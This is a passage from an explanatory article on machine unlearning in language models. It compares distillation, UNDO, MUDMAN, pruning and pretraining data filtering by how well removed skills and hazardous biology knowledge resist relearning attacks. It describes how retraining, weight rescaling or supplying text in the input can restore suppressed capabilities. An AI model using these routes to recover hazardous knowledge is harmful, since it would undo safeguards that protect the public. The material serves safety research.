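Lee and colleagues then tested relearning by training the teacher (the retrained model) and both students on the forgotten material for 500 steps, at ten different learning rates. The student that started from the original model relearned Korean, and multiplication and division, much faster than the teacher at every learning rate. The student that started from random weights relearned at about the same speed as the teacher.

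This experiment avoids two weaknesses of earlier relearning tests. All three networks began with nearly the same outputs, so none had to undo false labels or refusals first, and the retrained model provides a baseline for how long the skill takes to learn the first time. The student that started from the original weights probably relearned faster because those weights still held something useful for the forgotten skill. The outputs did not match exactly, and the small differences could in principle have helped it instead. This is much less likely, because the student with random starting weights also had a small mismatch and relearned slowly.

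### Why matching outputs leaves the skill in place

Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs, and training from the old weights tends to find a setting near them. A network with two weights shows the effect. Suppose it computes

$$f(x)=abx$$

and the skill is to answer 6 when $x=1$. The original network has $a=3$ and $b=2$. If training in small steps pushes the answer to 0, both weights shrink, but $a^2-b^2$ stays at 5 throughout. Training therefore ends with $b=0$ and $a=\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. A network that never learned the skill might have $a=0.1$ and $b=0$, and it also answers 0.

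The two networks give the same output for every input, but a small training step back towards the answer 6 changes the output in proportion to $a^2+b^2$. This is 5 for the first network and 0.01 for the second, so the first starts relearning 500 times as fast. In a real network, $a$ would correspond to the features in the earlier layers and $b$ to the layers that use them. Similarly, changing only the last layer of an image classifier can hide a class.

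A student that starts from random weights has no features from earlier training to keep. It develops only the features it needs to match the teacher's outputs, and it does not need to predict Korean to match a teacher that never learned Korean.

### Copying a model that forgot imperfectly

A developer who already had a retrained model would simply use it, so Lee and colleagues replaced this ideal teacher with models trained to forget by gradient difference, entropy training or RMU, which scrambles activations. They distilled each one into a randomly initialised network of the same design, using the original model's pretraining data and number of training steps.

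Entropy training produced a good teacher for the language task. The teacher's loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99 nats per token, while its loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38. A uniform output over the model's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of 12.45, so the teacher's predictions for Korean text were almost uniform. Gradient difference can raise the loss beyond that value, and at the same learning rate it raised the Korean loss to 35.1.

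Without distillation, all of these models relearned quickly. The entropy-trained model recovered Korean even though its output had been nearly uniform, so a flat output is no better evidence of removal than a low score. The distilled students relearned far more slowly, some at close to the retrained model's speed. Having to undo a flat output can't explain the slower relearning, because the undistilled models had to undo one too.

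The arithmetic results depended more on the teacher. The original model answered 87.5 per cent of addition and subtraction problems correctly and 86.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems. Entropy training lowered these scores to 80 and 1.3 per cent, and RMU lowered them to 62 and 6.8 per cent. Distilling the RMU model still slowed relearning, but less than distilling the entropy-trained model did, which Lee and colleagues attribute to RMU's poorer balance between retaining and forgetting. A student can learn any forbidden skill its teacher still shows, and it also inherits the teacher's lost abilities.

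Gradient difference was hard to tune here. After ten steps at one learning rate, the model still solved 83 per cent of the multiplication and division problems, but at a learning rate one seventh higher it solved only 1.5 per cent. One would expect such a sudden drop from a loss whose gradient grows as the model forgets.

For single facts, the choice of teacher could matter in another way. Training on random wrong labels makes 1948 the least likely founding year, so a student that copies the teacher's outputs learns the correct date as the year to avoid. A teacher that gives all four years equal probability would not reveal it there. The risk is probably smaller for whole skills and a large vocabulary, because nearly every token has a tiny probability and the KL divergence gives such tokens little weight. Lee and colleagues tested skills, so their results don't establish how well distillation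 removes individual facts.

Distillation needs far less labelling than retraining without the material, which would require finding all of it first. The forgetting step needed labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, and the copying step used unlabelled text, including Korean.

### Damaging a network and repairing it

Training a whole new network is expensive. UNDO, short for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs", starts from a damaged copy instead:

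1. Make the original model forget with an ordinary method, such as entropy training.
2. Copy the resulting model, shrink all the copy's weights and add random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the undamaged model's outputs, until it regains at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on retained material or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The second step sets the weights to

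$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{forgot}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{forgot}}$ are the weights after the first step and $N$ is a fresh set of random weights, like those of a new network. The constant $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ the size of the noise. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a random value of 0.30 give 0.218. Setting $\alpha=0$ changes nothing, and setting both constants to 1 gives a completely new network.

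More damage made forgetting last longer but also made repair take longer. On the language task, an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already slowed relearning noticeably, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking the weights without any noise can also work. This is surprising if the second step is meant to erase information, because dividing the shrunken weights by $1-\alpha$ recovers the old ones exactly. The benefit presumably comes from the repair, which trains the network to rebuild the skills that the teacher still shows but not the others.

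Lee and colleagues found that UNDO, at its strongest setting, was about as hard to reverse as retraining and took 60 to 80 per cent as many training steps. But each distillation step also has to run the teacher, which adds roughly a third to the computation when teacher and student are the same size. That would bring the total to between 80 and 107 per cent of the computation for retraining, so the saving may be mostly in labelling data. A company that already plans to distill a model into a smaller, cheaper one would need little extra computation to make the original forget first.

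They also compared UNDO with methods designed to resist relearning, including RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the output. Both deteriorated considerably during 500 steps of relearning. On the two small tasks, UNDO held up better at every stage of the attack.

### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

The results were weaker on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights that Google had pretrained on two trillion tokens. They first had another language model turn the hazardous and harmless texts into questions and answers, because the originals differed in so many incidental ways. A forgetting method could reach a low loss by using those differences to tell the two sets apart, without forgetting much of what the test covers.

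They then applied UNDO, with $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise, to models that had been made to forget by entropy training or RMU. In both cases, UNDO slowed relearning under the most effective of several attacks, some of which began by shrinking the weights slightly. It also lowered accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, by about five percentage points on average. Other methods balanced lasting forgetting and general knowledge about as well, so UNDO had no clear advantage here.

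Stronger damage was not feasible. The original model's MMLU accuracy was 55 per cent. After repair, accuracy was 49 per cent with $\alpha=0.25$, 37 per cent with 0.35 and 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing, with 0.6.

Lee and colleagues blame insufficient repair, because they distilled Gemma on only 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent of the amount used in pretraining. At an $\alpha$ of 0.6, the small models had needed about 20 per cent of their pretraining data for arithmetic and 35 per cent for language. For Gemma, those shares would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. The explanation is plausible, since the small models did recover with enough data, but for Gemma it is still a prediction. Korean and multiplication are also easier to separate from the retained material than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology. There was no version of Gemma without the hazardous knowledge for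 comparison, so the WMDP results don't measure how close UNDO came to removing it.

### How far the weights move

Siddiqui and colleagues proposed in 2025 that forgetting may be easy to reverse because training stops near the old weights, and that moving further away might make it last. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, tested this on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. They measured the distance between the weights before and after forgetting, then retrained each model on a mixture of forgotten and retained examples. The scores below are extraction strength, averaged over three sizes of forget set for a Llama model with one billion weights. Lower scores mean better forgetting.

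| Method | Distance moved | Extraction after forgetting | Extraction after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 81.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The two pruning methods, which set weights to zero, moved the model more than a hundred times as far as the other methods did, and less of the forgotten material returned with retraining. Beyond that, distance predicts poorly how much returns. NPO and RMU moved the model almost equally far, yet retraining recovered more than twice as much after RMU. Chen and colleagues' own method, forget-retain pruning, moved the model less than selective pruning did, but its forgetting lasted slightly longer.

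Their method removes weights whose inputs are much more active on forgotten text than on retained text. The gradient for a weight is proportional to its input, so later training on retained text can hardly change a weight whose input stays near zero. Chen and colleagues used this to score how well any weight change targets such weights. The score's rank correlation with the amount of recovery was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. When they excluded their own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. However, the score mainly separates pruning from ordinary training and distinguishes poorly between methods like NPO and RMU. Pruning also made the model somewhat less useful, with a utility score of 0.49 after forgetting compared with 0.60 for the retrained model.

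### Forgetting against a simulated attacker

Another approach keeps the old network but prepares it for retraining. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suggest that ordinary forgetting stops too early. Once a skill no longer affects the output, the gradient can't locate the weights behind it, even if most of them are intact. Their method, MUDMAN, keeps reviving the skill in a copy of the model:

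1. Copy the model at regular intervals and train the copy on the forget set, as an attacker would.
2. Compute the forgetting gradient on this copy, where the skill is active again, and scale it to length 1.
3. Set to zero every entry whose sign differs from that of the average recent retain gradient.
4. Use the remaining entries to change the main model, which also takes ordinary training steps on the retain set.

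Training against a simulated attacker is a form of meta-learning, because each update accounts for later learning. The third step resembles SAGO, which also compares signs weight by weight. With a retain gradient of (3, 1) and a forget gradient of (−1, 2), MUDMAN's forgetting step uses (0, 2), so to a first approximation it cannot harm retain-set performance.

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on three language models with 14 million to about one billion weights. They report a 40 per cent improvement over TAR, an earlier method that uses simulated attackers, although they left out TAR's first stage to simplify the comparison. Most of the gain came from the sign rule. Meta-learning and scaling the gradient helped in most cases.

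The gain on hazardous biology was modest. After the same retraining, a model that had not forgotten anything scored 43.5 per cent on WMDP's biology questions. One of the researchers called the drop from this level "underwhelming" in a discussion below *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, which describes the same work. He thought the method was still not selective enough, and that the biology texts used for unlearning overlapped too little with the test. A newer technique, apparently an early form of CIR, had lowered a similar score from 40 to 28 per cent.

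MUDMAN may also be tuned too closely to its test, because an automated search chose its settings by how well forgetting survived one fixed kind of retraining. In the same discussion, Deeb's co-author on the split-fact test argued that meta-learning tends to be weak against attacks it didn't train against. He expected random damage, as in UNDO, to be more promising when the attack isn't known in advance. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run the split-fact test, so it is unclear whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

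The two approaches can work together. The progress report recommends distillation when a developer can afford it, but points out that the teacher still needs careful forgetting first, because any damage to its abilities passes to the student.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A developer who has not yet trained the model can filter the training data instead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the final stage of training. Neither filter noticeably reduced general ability.

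The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of related biology text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. It is also a much harder test than Lee and colleagues' small experiments, which stopped at 500 steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles activations on hazardous text.

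O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, which is higher than the 43.5 per cent in the MUDMAN experiment. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. Results on the full test, including those for MUDMAN and UNDO, may partly reflect guessing.

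They also tried teaching the model false biology, which is similar to training on wrong labels but on a larger scale. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous texts with errors, then added these versions to the last stage of pretraining. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the model's test scores, perhaps because the texts still taught it how to guess on biology questions.

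Filtering depends on finding the material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that tolerates more mistakes. The method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, lets text labelled as being on that subject update only this part, and sets the part's weights to zero after training. Unlabelled text on the subject tends to update the same part, so missed documents do less harm. In tests on a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia, relearning biology took 13 million tokens of biology text after RMU, 85 million with a mild filter, and 92 million with either a strict filter or the new method. The new method needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

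Finer filtering may help more as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. For the largest models tested, document filtering left the model about as capable on the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with one thirtieth of the compute. With token filtering, that fraction was less than one seven-thousandth.

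However, the scale of a network's weights also affects how fast it relearns, so slow relearning doesn't always mean that information is missing. In the two-weight network, dividing $a$ by 22.4 and multiplying $b$ by the same number leaves every output unchanged, but makes the forgetful network relearn as slowly as the ignorant one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found a similar effect in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Rescaling some weights without changing the outputs could close most of the gap in relearning speed between a filtered and an unfiltered model, or even reverse it. Their runs lasted only a few hundred steps, so they don't show that the filtered model would match the unfiltered one over 10,000 steps. Still, the results make slow relearning weaker evidence of removal, including for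 UNDO, which changes the scale of all the weights before repairing them.

A model that never learned the material can still use it if someone includes it in the input. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when they could read the summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The ability to use supplied material can be an advantage for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the developer could give trusted researchers access to a database of hazardous biology and withhold it from everyone else.
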